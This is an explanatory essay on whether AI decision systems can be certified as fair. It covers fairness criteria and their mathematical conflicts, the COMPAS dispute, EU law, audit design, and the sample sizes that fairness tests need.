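# Can fairness be certified? Models, deployments and policies

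## What a fairness certificate says, and about what

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or a benefit. These systems can treat some groups worse than others, for instance because they learned from records of past discrimination or because their training data included too few people from those groups. The field of algorithmic fairness tries to measure and correct this. One remedy is a fairness certificate, a formal statement by a named issuer that a system met defined requirements of fair treatment.

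Some researchers think that, with a good enough procedure, an algorithm can be declared fair once and everyone else can rely on that afterwards. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022) describes such a procedure. The examiner identifies the protected attributes in the data, such as sex or ethnicity, names the privileged and unprivileged group for each, and sets a tolerance band. The procedure then checks the training data and the trained model, and scores the system as a whole. If the values fall inside the band, the agency can issue a certificate. The procedure takes a dataset and a model as input, and no step concerns the people who will use the model or what they want it for.

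Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this way of thinking is a category error, because fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as employment or criminal justice and not to the tools inside them. For example, the makers of a tool that scores defendants' risk of missing their court date may guarantee that racial disparity stays below some percentage if the court uses the recommended cutoffs. But judges follow such scores only some of the time, so the guarantee may not hold for actual defendants, and it may be meaningless if a judge's departures from the scores are biased. Selbst and colleagues want designers to treat fairness as a process that includes the people and institutions around the tool.

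The two camps disagree less than this suggests. *Towards Fairness Certification in Artificial Intelligence* (Tommasi, Bucci and colleagues, 2021) supports certificates but also calls for a running record of how the algorithm behaves after its release. And an examiner can accept the category-error argument and still truthfully report a measurement of a model. The argument is only that readers shouldn't treat that measurement as a verdict on the whole court or hiring process. So it matters a great deal exactly what a certificate is about.

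### Three layers of one hiring tool

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applications, and an employer uses it to choose whom to interview. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

The model layer consists only of the trained algorithm, which turns an application into a score. An examiner can test it on old applications without meeting the employer.

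The deployment layer is the model as this employer uses it: the version it runs, the people who apply there, the steps before and after the score, and the recruiters who act on the score. Recruiters may interview everyone above the cutoff or skip some. The applicants may also differ from the people in the examiner's file, which statisticians call distribution shift.

The policy layer consists of the rules that the tool is used to carry out. Someone has decided what the score predicts, which score earns an interview, what happens to everybody else and whether they can appeal. These decisions can be unfair even when the algorithm makes no mistakes. Suppose the employer wants to predict how long a recruit will stay, and women have tended to leave early because their managers treated them badly. Even a perfectly accurate prediction would then give female applicants lower scores because of how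 the firm treated its female employees.

Regulators tend to care about more than the model. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four British regulators, uses the term "decision architecture" for the whole process of reaching a decision, including any human review. The regulators want to know how the algorithm fits into that process as well as how it computes its output.

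### Facebook's version of the split

In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) describe how their team at Facebook (now Meta) examined the company's large systems, such as those that find and remove bullying posts. They arrived at a similar division, with three levels. At the product level, the team asks whether the product's goals are consistent with treating people fairly, and how it should trade one party's interests against another's. At the policy level, it asks whether the rules, such as the ban on bullying as written, cover what particular groups experience. At the implementation level, it checks empirically whether the models make the intended trade-off between kinds of error for every group, and whether the human labelers apply the rules correctly.

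The split is useful because different people fix each kind of fault. Engineers can fix a badly trained model, policy writers can revise a rule that is too narrow, and leadership may need to rethink a product with the wrong goals, at some expense. If the model shows no disparities but concerns about fairness remain, the team knows to look at the rules and the product.

Facebook's levels do not exactly match the hiring tool's three layers. Facebook's product and policy levels together make up most of the policy layer. Its implementation level covers the model and some of the human work around it, which belongs to the deployment layer.

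To show how the levels interact, Bakalar and colleagues use the example of a doctor who must decide which patients get chemotherapy, knowing only each patient's risk of cancer. If the doctor, after taking advice, judges an untreated cancer to be four times as bad as needless chemotherapy, then for a patient whose probability of cancer is p, the expected harm is 1 − p with treatment and 4p without it. Treatment is therefore better when p is above 1/5. In general, if a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/(1 + c). This cutoff is the same for men and women if c is the same, even though 26% of the women and 22% of the men in the example have cancer.

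The figure of four is a value judgment, which the paper assigns to the product and policy levels. Whether doctors treat both sexes from a risk of 20% upward is a matter of implementation, and an examiner can check it by working backwards from the thresholds they use. If they treat women from a risk of 25% and men from about 16%, they are acting as though a missed cancer were three times as bad as needless treatment for women, and five times as bad for men. The examiner can calculate these ratios, but only the people responsible for the policy can tell whether the difference is a considered choice or a mistake.

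In its summary of the paper, Facebook (2021) called fairness "a process, not simply a property of a system". The paper describes fairness as "never fully 'solved'" because people disagree about what it requires, their views and the products change, and monitoring may reveal that earlier fixes caused harm themselves. It also says it would be irresponsible to claim that tools or checklists are enough. However, this is a company describing its own practice, and the paper works out the measurements for the implementation level in detail but leaves running the process to future work. The paper is good evidence that a large firm found the layers useful, but much weaker evidence that the process made its products fairer.

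### The parts of a certificate

If fairness must be maintained at several layers and over time, a certificate is only as useful as its description of what the issuer examined and when. A complete certificate has seven parts, shown here for the hiring tool with invented entries.

| Part | Entry for the hiring tool | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | Screening model 2.1, with a cutoff of 70 points | A retrained model can behave differently under the same name |
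| Criterion | The tool passes equal shares of the qualified applicants in groups A and B | The same tool can fail another criterion |
| Tolerance | A gap of at most 2 percentage points | Exact equality hardly ever occurs in real data |
| Population | The 2,000 people who applied for this employer's warehouse jobs in 2025 | Other applicants can produce other results |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | The result describes the system at one time |
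| Issuer | A named auditing firm, with a note of who paid it | Readers can judge its competence and independence |
| Conditions that end it | Twelve months, retraining, a new cutoff or another kind of job | Readers know when to stop relying on it |

Proposals and laws already call for several of these. Tommasi and colleagues want the protected attributes defined and the tolerance declared as a number, ε. If the criterion is that both groups receive the favorable decision at the same rate, for example, the two rates must differ by less than ε. They also want the certifier to rank the criteria or drop some, because a system can satisfy all of them at once only in special cases. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* says that when the provider withholds the training data, the certificate should mention which checks the agency could not make.

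The certificates that outside bodies issue under the EU's AI Act contain the provider's name and address, the conclusions of the examination, any conditions for validity, and the data that identify the system, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. They cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, not only fairness. According to the Commission's *Article 44* page, they expire after at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, unless a new assessment extends them.

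Four years is a long time for a model. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum points out that some firms retrain theirs every week or even every day, and that earlier performance figures may not hold afterwards. It adds that a certificate applies only to particular uses of an algorithm. The conditions in the last row of the table therefore include events as well as a period of time. The hiring certificate should lapse on the day the employer starts using the tool to pick managers, even if its term has not ended.

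### Checklists, audits and conformity assessments

People use "certified", "audited" and "assessed" loosely, and the differences matter to anyone who has to rely on the result.

A checklist is a set of questions or tasks that a team works through while it builds or buys a system. A completed checklist records that the team considered each item, though the team may have considered some of them badly.

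An audit is an examination of a system against stated questions or criteria. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum uses the word for three types of examination. A governance audit covers an organization's policies and paperwork, an empirical audit covers its system's inputs and outputs, and a technical audit covers the data, code and methods inside the system. An audit need not end in a pass or a fail. The Forum warns that, without commonly agreed standards, an audit can provide advice but not assurance.

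*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a stricter variety, the criterion audit. An independent outsider judges the system against public criteria, each precise enough for the evidence to settle whether the system meets it, and then publishes at least part of the result. The audit must reach a verdict, which a court or a customer needs in order to know whether the tool met a requirement. The paper contrasts this audit with a risk assessment, whose output is open-ended, such as a ranked list of possible harms. An employer who wants to find out what might go wrong needs that kind of list.

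A certificate is the formal statement that may follow such a verdict. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard on the subject, covers products of every kind and is not specific to AI. It defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that an object fulfills specified requirements. In AI regulation, the term usually refers more narrowly to the legal procedure for showing that a product meets a law's requirements. The standard uses "attestation" for issuing the statement that results from an assessment. According to a note to that definition, which the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X reprints in *Attestation*, the statement does not by itself provide any legal guarantee, so an employer with a certified hiring tool can still lose a discrimination case.

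Who carries out an assessment matters as much as what it is called. ISO/IEC calls an assessment first-party when the provider of the object carries it out, second-party when someone with an interest in using the object does, such as an employer considering buying the tool, and third-party when the assessor is independent of both. An assessment by a consultant under the provider's control is still first-party. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* is a little more permissive about money, allowing an auditor to take a fee from the company under audit if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

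In ISO/IEC's terms, a provider that vouches for its own product issues a declaration, and only a third party certifies. Others use the term "certification" more loosely. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes how researchers assessed their own system for recognizing emotions in faces, using a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organization. They concluded that the system met the requirements for fairness and reliability. Its accuracy was 68.19%, above the required minimum of 60%, and the gaps between demographic groups were within limits they considered acceptable. Independent certification would add something, as the researchers acknowledge, because they built the system, tested it and announced the result themselves.

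Under the original wording of the AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of hiring tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves, with no outside body involved. The rules for this class of system apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

### One tool, several measures

To see what an examiner computes, suppose 1,000 people from each of two protected groups, A and B, apply to the employer. In group A, 500 are qualified, and in group B, 200 are. The tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups. The example assumes that the examiner knows who is qualified, but most employers don't know this about the applicants they reject.

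So 400 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants from group A pass, 450 in all. From group B, 160 qualified and 80 unqualified applicants pass, 240 in all. The usual fairness measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Qualified applicants ÷ all applicants | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | Applicants who pass ÷ all applicants | 45% | 24% |
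| Impact ratio | Selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| True positive rate | Qualified who pass ÷ all qualified | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | Unqualified who pass ÷ all unqualified | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | Qualified who pass ÷ all who pass | 89% | 67% |

If the criterion is equal true and false positive rates, the tool meets it exactly, because an applicant's group doesn't change the chance of a positive decision for either qualified or unqualified applicants.

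The tool fails a test of selection rates. Tommasi and colleagues define demographic parity as equal selection rates, and here the rates are 21 percentage points apart. American employment regulators have used a looser standard, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate is 53% of the highest group's. That would not settle a lawsuit. As Selbst and colleagues explain, the employer can still show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and the other side can answer that an equally effective and less discriminatory one was available.

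It also fails on precision. Of the people who pass, nearly nine in ten from group A are qualified, but only two in three from group B. A recruiter who notices this may trust a pass from group B less, which would hurt the 160 qualified people in that group who passed.

Both failures come from the difference in base rates. If b is the base rate, the tool's selection rate is 0.8b + 0.1(1 − b), which is 45% when b is 50% and 24% when b is 20%. Precision is 0.8b divided by the selection rate, so it also falls as b falls. The model's error rates are the same across groups, so one issuer could truthfully certify it on that criterion while another, using the four-fifths rule, could truthfully refuse.

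All of these measures compare groups. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people receive similar treatment. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that deciding who counts as similar already requires a value judgment.

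## Why the choice of criterion cannot be settled by a test

The hiring tool in the example makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but a pass from group B is less reliable than a pass from group A. As long as one group contains a larger share of qualified people, the software company can't build a tool that equalizes both measures, unless the tool never passes an unqualified applicant. This follows from arithmetic, so more testing won't change it, and somebody has to choose which measure matters.

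### The arithmetic behind the conflict

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of qualified people who pass is N × p × true positive rate, and the number of unqualified people who pass is N × (1 − p) × false positive rate. If precision is 80%, one unqualified person passes for every four qualified ones, and in general (1 − precision)/precision unqualified people pass for each qualified one. So

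(1 − p) × false positive rate = p × true positive rate × (1 − precision)/precision

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × true positive rate.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to show that two groups with different base rates can't have both equal precision and equal error rates. The result follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any yes-or-no decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

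Suppose the company retrains the hiring tool until precision and the true positive rate are both 80% in both groups. For group A, where half the applicants are qualified, the false positive rate must be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B, where a fifth are qualified, it must be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. An unqualified applicant from group A now has four times the chance of an interview that an unqualified applicant from group B has. The company can move this inequality around, but it can't get rid of it:

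| Version of the tool | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 80% and 80% | 10% and 10% | 89% and 67% |
| Equal precision and true positive rate | 80% and 80% | **20% and 5%** | 80% and 80% |
| Equal precision and false positive rate | **20% and 80%** | 5% and 5% | 80% and 80% |

Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. When error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the original tool, this is 30 points × 0.7, or the 21 points found earlier. When base rates differ, the gap is zero only if qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely to pass. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) adds that an examiner can compute selection rates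 without knowing who was truly qualified, but needs reliable information about that to compute error rates. In practice, the available data may therefore determine which criterion is used before anyone has debated the choice.

Many tools produce a probability instead of a pass or fail. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for these tools in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 70%, for example, are truly positive. The second is that truly positive people get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that truly negative people also get the same average score in both groups.

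The proof starts from calibration, which makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of unqualified applicants and y that of qualified ones, with both averages the same across groups. Then 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 in group A, and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 in group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the tool must give every unqualified person a zero and every qualified person a one. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this also applies to human decision-makers, so an employer can't avoid the problem by going back to recruiters.

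Moving the cutoff doesn't help either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a cutoff of 0.5, precision is similar (73.1% and 68.5%), but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and no other cutoff closes the gap. A separate cutoff for each group can equalize the error rates, but then people with the same score get different decisions.

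### Exceptions and tolerances

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears in only two cases. If the base rates are equal, the equations for the two groups are the same. If prediction is perfect, there are no errors to distribute. They also prove that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the data must come close to one of these cases.

But real tolerances are often well above zero. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners may accept gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. In their analysis and in experiments on five real datasets, they found many possible models that kept precision and both error rates within small tolerances, even when base rates differed moderately.

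For example, if group A has a base rate of 50% and a precision and true positive rate of 80%, its false positive rate is 20%. If group B has a base rate of 40%, a precision of 77% and a true positive rate of 83%, its false positive rate is 16.5%. The groups then differ by less than 5 points in precision, true positive rate and false positive rate. Perhaps the most useful point in the paper is that an examiner who knows the base rates and the tolerances can do much of this calculation before anyone trains a model.

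Bell and colleagues also found that a shortage of places can make the criteria easier to satisfy together. Suppose the employer has few interview slots, and the tool passes only 16% of qualified applicants in each group, with a precision of 80%. With the original base rates of 50% and 20%, the false positive rates are 4% and 1%. The 3-point gap is within a 5-point tolerance, but one group's rate is four times the other's. A certificate therefore has to state whether its tolerance is a difference or a ratio.

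A provider also cannot simply create equal base rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates matched. The usual measures then showed parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they checked against data from an audit study.

Another option is to relax what must be equal. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work that requires calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only in the decisions based on them. Both requirements can be met under certain conditions, so this approach works for some systems, but an examiner would have to check those conditions for each one.

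Even with equal base rates, passing a longer list of criteria doesn't establish fairness in general. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if the two groups' data differ at all, a system that passes any finite list of criteria fails some other criterion. Each criterion checks for one kind of difference between the groups, and a finite list always leaves other kinds unchecked. The theorem counts against any certificate that describes a system only as "fair". It is less of a problem for certificates in general, because the criterion that fails may measure a statistical difference that nobody has any reason to care about. Smola and Smola also show that, under some assumptions about the data, well-chosen additional criteria shrink the largest difference that can stay hidden.

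### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers studying educational and employment tests had found conflicts of this kind by the 1970s, as Smola and Smola recount. The public heard about them in May 2016 through ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a news investigation of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

ProPublica's reporters compared defendants' risk scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to have a low-risk label. The reporters concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

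Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (now trading as equivant), rejected this in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, which is equal precision. It also accused the reporters of neglecting base rates. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that its analysis had accounted for the groups' different reoffending rates. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores and colleagues defended the tool as calibrated.

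Chouldechova then reanalyzed the data on 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and its precision was about equal for the two groups at any high-risk cutoff of 4 or more on its ten-point scale. Its error rates differed between the groups across the range of cutoffs. Of the black defendants, 51% reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. If precision and true positive rates were equal, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS flagged a larger share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants.

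Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a processing error in the data that had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes precision but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A deeper problem is that such data record arrests rather than offences, so if the police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high.

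The argument showed that both sides had measured something real, and that Northpointe could not have equalized the error rates without giving up equal precision. It didn't settle whether COMPAS was fair. A group of researchers wrote in The Washington Post (2016) that the disagreement was about an ethical question, what fairness means for an algorithm. ProPublica quoted the view that the scores might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how far to trust a label, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely they are to get the wrong one.

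The choice of criterion also depends on what happens to people labeled high-risk. If they stay in jail, a false positive detains someone who would not have reoffended. But Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, and in that case a false positive gives someone support they didn't need. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly suggests equal false positive rates for detention, equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets. These are sensible starting points, but they are judgments about harm that no one could have derived from the COMPAS data.

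### Why European law resists a formula

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European non-discrimination law deliberately leaves the choice of criterion open. They mostly discuss indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A claimant has to identify the disadvantaged group, find people in a comparable situation, show a sufficiently serious disadvantage and bring acceptable evidence. The other side may then try to justify the rule. Courts decide each of these points case by case.

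The first choice is which population the statistics should cover. The European Court of Justice rejected statistics about part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule covered all of Germany. A German court accepted figures for Bavaria because the rule in that case covered only Bavarian civil servants. The equivalent population for a job advertisement on a global platform is far from obvious. It could be everyone who might see the advertisement, everyone who applied or only the qualified applicants.

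The thresholds also vary. The European Court of Justice has found a presumption of discrimination where women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the people affected, and one of its advocates general thought 60% would probably be too few. A smaller disparity can be enough if it has persisted for years. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal, and the Court considered the difference too small. The requirement would also pass the American four-fifths rule, since 68.9 is 89% of 77.4. Yet women were 38% more likely than men to be excluded, at 31.1% against 22.6%. Courts sometimes need no statistics. The European Court of Justice held that a preference for applicants who had done military service plainly disadvantaged women in Germany, because only men had to serve.

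Wachter and colleagues consider this flexibility valuable because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the harm, the group and its history. If developers write one threshold into their software, they take over a decision that belongs to judges. But Wachter and colleagues also see a danger that, where the law names no measure, a company can pick the one that makes its system look fairest.

They propose a measurement, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the people accepted with its share of those rejected, after adjusting for a legitimate factor. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. In published figures for six departments, women were 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. After adjustment for department, they were 42% of those admitted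 and 40% of those rejected. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

Whether that adjustment excuses the university is a separate question, since someone could reasonably ask why the departments that women preferred had so few places. Wachter and colleagues leave this to the courts and say that their statistic can't establish illegal discrimination by itself. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) reaches the compatible conclusion that both fairness metrics and legal reasoning rest on value judgments that often go unstated.

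The argument is convincing against software that claims to certify legal compliance, but much weaker against measurement. The paper itself calls for more measurement, arguing that judges' intuition is likely to fail with algorithms because people may never learn that a system has put them at a disadvantage.

### Certificates that name their criterion

A fairness criterion can therefore serve as a diagnostic, in the way that a high temperature tells a doctor to look further. Examiners who use criteria like this should report several at once. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* warns that a single metric can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see. (The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a more basic objection, that such measurements mostly serve to justify the status quo.)

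A certificate can go further than a diagnosis if it states which definition of fairness it uses. Know-Center, an Austrian research center, accepts in a white paper that nobody can certify an application as fair in general, and proposes certifying that it is "fair in the following sense". The developer defines the criterion for the particular use and justifies it. The certifier reviews whether the criterion makes sense and whether it leaves out any harm, checks the measurements, and explains the definition in the final report in words users can follow.

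This reply fully answers the impossibility theorems, since a claim about one criterion doesn't conflict with them. Its weak point is the developer's justification for choosing that criterion. The developer wants to pass, so the certifier needs grounds for rejecting its choice. Brookings' *Fairness in machine learning* recommends that designers choose the metric before release and involve users and other affected people in the choice. That would give the certifier something to check the developer's reasons against, and make it harder for the developer to choose a metric after seeing the results.

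### Choosing after the results are in

A provider that sees the original hiring tool pass a test for equal error rates but fail tests for equal selection rates and equal precision may be tempted to claim that equal error rates were what mattered all along.

A fairness result can change even when the criterion stays the same. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) uses multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers rerun a study with every combination of the choices they could plausibly have made. The models used census survey data to predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance. The fairness measure was the gap between racial groups in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever was larger, on a scale from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap).

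They built 61,440 models by varying nine design decisions, such as which variables to use and where to put the cutoff, and evaluated each model in 28 ways. An evaluation could compare each racial group separately or white people with everyone else. It could keep or drop certain small groups, and it could use the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens. This produced 1,720,320 values of the same measure.

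For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst values were at least 0.9 apart, although the model itself had not changed. For 5.80%, the values covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Two models that Simson and colleagues examined closely scored 0.638 and 1.000 under their standard evaluation, but both could reach a perfect 0 under a different one.

Results probably vary less than this in real audits. The study covers a single task and deliberately includes bad practices such as leaving out minorities. The measure also takes the largest gap between any two groups, so a group with a handful of members can push it towards 1. Still, an examiner could easily defend comparing white people with everyone else, and the study found that this comparison can hide unequal treatment of particular minorities.

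When Simson and colleagues compared the 61,440 models under one fixed evaluation, about 77% of the variation in the measure came from how they divided the data into training and test sets, where they put the cutoff, and the interaction of the two. Companies often set the cutoff late, for reasons such as budget, without checking fairness again.

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) points out that complainants may also have an incentive to find violations that don't exist, and a lucky split of the data can make one appear. The paper proposes repeating the split many times and taking the median p-value, which a single lucky split barely affects. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no violation. The test then reports a violation only if the median is below half the usual threshold.

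Choices that averaging can't handle are best made before the audit. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) sets out a protocol for insurance prices in which the auditor selects the criterion in advance. The system passes only if the whole confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, lies inside the tolerance band. The draft European standard on bias also requires tolerances to be fixed in advance. If the tolerance is 2 points and the gap turns out to be 3, the system fails, whereas an issuer free to set the tolerance afterwards could call 5 points reasonable and pass the system.

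The commitment should include the assumptions behind the test. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) simulates audits of decisions about people in different parts of a city. The simulated system is fair, but outcomes cluster in some neighborhoods for harmless reasons. An auditor who assumes that a fair city would have no such clustering wrongly flags 15.9% of the cities, compared with 5.3% under the correct assumption. The data and the measured disparity are the same in both cases, so an auditor who could choose the assumption after seeing the data could often determine the verdict.

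A provider can get around early commitment by testing its system privately and then committing to a criterion that it already knows the system will pass. An issuer can make this harder by setting the criterion itself, based on who gets hurt by which error, and by publishing the results on the other measures next to the verdict. Simson and colleagues suggest publishing the scores from every plausible evaluation. This takes little computing for a finished model, and it lets readers see whether the provider's preferred result is typical or the best of 28.

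## Estimating a model's fairness from samples

Once an examiner has committed to a criterion and a tolerance, they check the model by estimating the gap between groups from a sample. For the hiring tool, the examiner draws applications at random from the kind of people the tool will screen, runs each one through it and records who passes. The examiner also records each applicant's group and, if the criterion concerns errors, whether the applicant was actually qualified. From these records, the examiner calculates each group's rate and the gap between the groups, then works out how far this gap could be from the true one and compares the whole range with the tolerance.

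The range matters even if the tool always gives the same application the same score, because a different sample of a thousand applicants would have produced a slightly different gap. Auditors sometimes miscalculate the range. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* points out that the usual regression formulas treat an insurer's price as if it contained random noise, when only the choice of customer profiles is random. Correcting this for a set of Illinois car insurers raised some margins of error and lowered others, by a factor of up to 2.6.

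### How many people a test needs

Suppose the examiner wants to know the gap in selection rates to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is sufficient whatever the true rates are. Under this inequality, the chance that a rate measured on n people is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The examiner can allow each group's rate an error of 2.5 points, with a 2.5% chance of exceeding it. Solving 2e^(−2n × 0.025²) = 0.025 gives about 3,500 people per group. (Applying the inequality to the gap itself, instead of to each rate separately, brings this down to about 1,480.)

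The normal approximation requires fewer people because it makes use of the rates. If the selection rates are a and b, the margin of error is

1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n].

With the hiring tool's rates of 45% and 24%, the margin of error on the gap falls to 5 points at about 660 people per group. An examiner who can't guess the rates in advance can plan for the worst case, 50% in both groups, which requires about 770 people per group. The example has 1,000 applicants per group, so the margin on its 21-point gap is about 4 points, and there is little doubt that the gap is large.

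Error rates take more data to estimate. As Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN*, a true positive rate is calculated only from people who are truly positive, so the number of them in the smaller group limits the precision. The hiring tool passed 80% of the 500 qualified applicants in group A and 80% of the 200 in group B. The measured gap is zero, but the margin of error is 6.6 points, which is larger than the 2-point tolerance in the sample certificate at the start. That certificate is still correct about the 2,000 applicants, because the examiner looked at all of them, but it can't support a promise about next year's applicants.

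Sampling error is much larger when a group is small. Suppose an employer selects 10 of 40 applicants from one group and 300 of 1,000 from another. The impact ratio is 25% divided by 30%, or 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the employer had selected one fewer person from the smaller group, the ratio would have been 0.75 and failed. The 95% interval, computed on the logarithm of the ratio, runs from about 0.48 to 1.44, so the smaller group's true chance of selection could be about half the other group's or almost one and a half times as high.

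The normal approximation also becomes unreliable with so few people. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use it only if each group contains at least 30 accepted and 30 rejected people. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the counts and simulates the range of plausible gaps. The resulting interval reflects the uncertainty better, but a small group still provides little evidence. They calculate that if a system rejects 90% of people overall, their test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are rejected.

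### Why "no significant difference" proves little

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are inconsistent with there being no gap. The data for the 40 applicants above are consistent with no gap, so the examiner would report no significant difference, but they are also consistent with a ratio of 0.5. A provider could get this reassuring result for almost any tool by testing very few people. With a huge sample, the test flags even a gap of a fraction of a percentage point that nobody would mind.

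Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, compare two presumptions, which they call the optimist's and the pessimist's. The optimist considers a model fair until the data show otherwise, and the pessimist considers it unfair until the data show otherwise. Suppose the standard is that the model must be right at least 70% of the time for every group, and one group has 40 members in the test. With their formulas, the optimist passes the model if it is right about 23 of them, while the pessimist requires 33. Under the optimist's rule, a provider with a bad model has a reason not to collect more data, since more data could expose it. (This didn't show up when they trained models on growing shares of benchmark datasets, because the models themselves improved.)

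Readers of a certificate want positive evidence of fairness, so the examiner has to start by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and pass the system only if the data rule this out. The usual method is equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that a generic medicine works like the original. The interval rule in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, described earlier, follows the same reasoning. Under that protocol, a system fails if the whole interval lies outside the tolerance band. If it neither passes nor fails, the verdict is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass.

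This requires a large sample. Suppose the tolerance is 2 points and the hiring tool passes 80% of qualified applicants in both groups. To have an 80% chance of certifying this tool, the examiner needs about 6,850 qualified people per group. Only a fifth of group B's applicants are qualified, so the examiner needs more than 34,000 applicants from that group. If the true gap is 1 point, which is still acceptable, the number of qualified people needed per group rises to nearly 20,000. Few employers have that many applicants. They can accept a wider tolerance, or they can pool their data with other employers, in which case the certificate covers a mixture of workplaces instead of their own.

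*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) reports a real test of this kind. Anterior tested its own software, which it sells to help American health insurers decide whether to approve a treatment in advance. It compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the difference in disagreement rates between groups. The software disagreed with the nurses in 5.8% of women's cases and 6.3% of men's. The interval for the difference ran from −1.74 to 0.65 points, well within the tolerance.

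The result for the patient's race, which appeared in only 920 cases, was less clear. The simple interval, from −4.82 to 3.68 points, was inside the band, but after adjustment for the medical guideline and the patient's sex it ran from −4.72 to 5.50, so its upper end was outside. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly called the evidence inconclusive. Their tolerance is generous, though. With error rates of around 6%, it would allow one group nearly twice as many errors as another.

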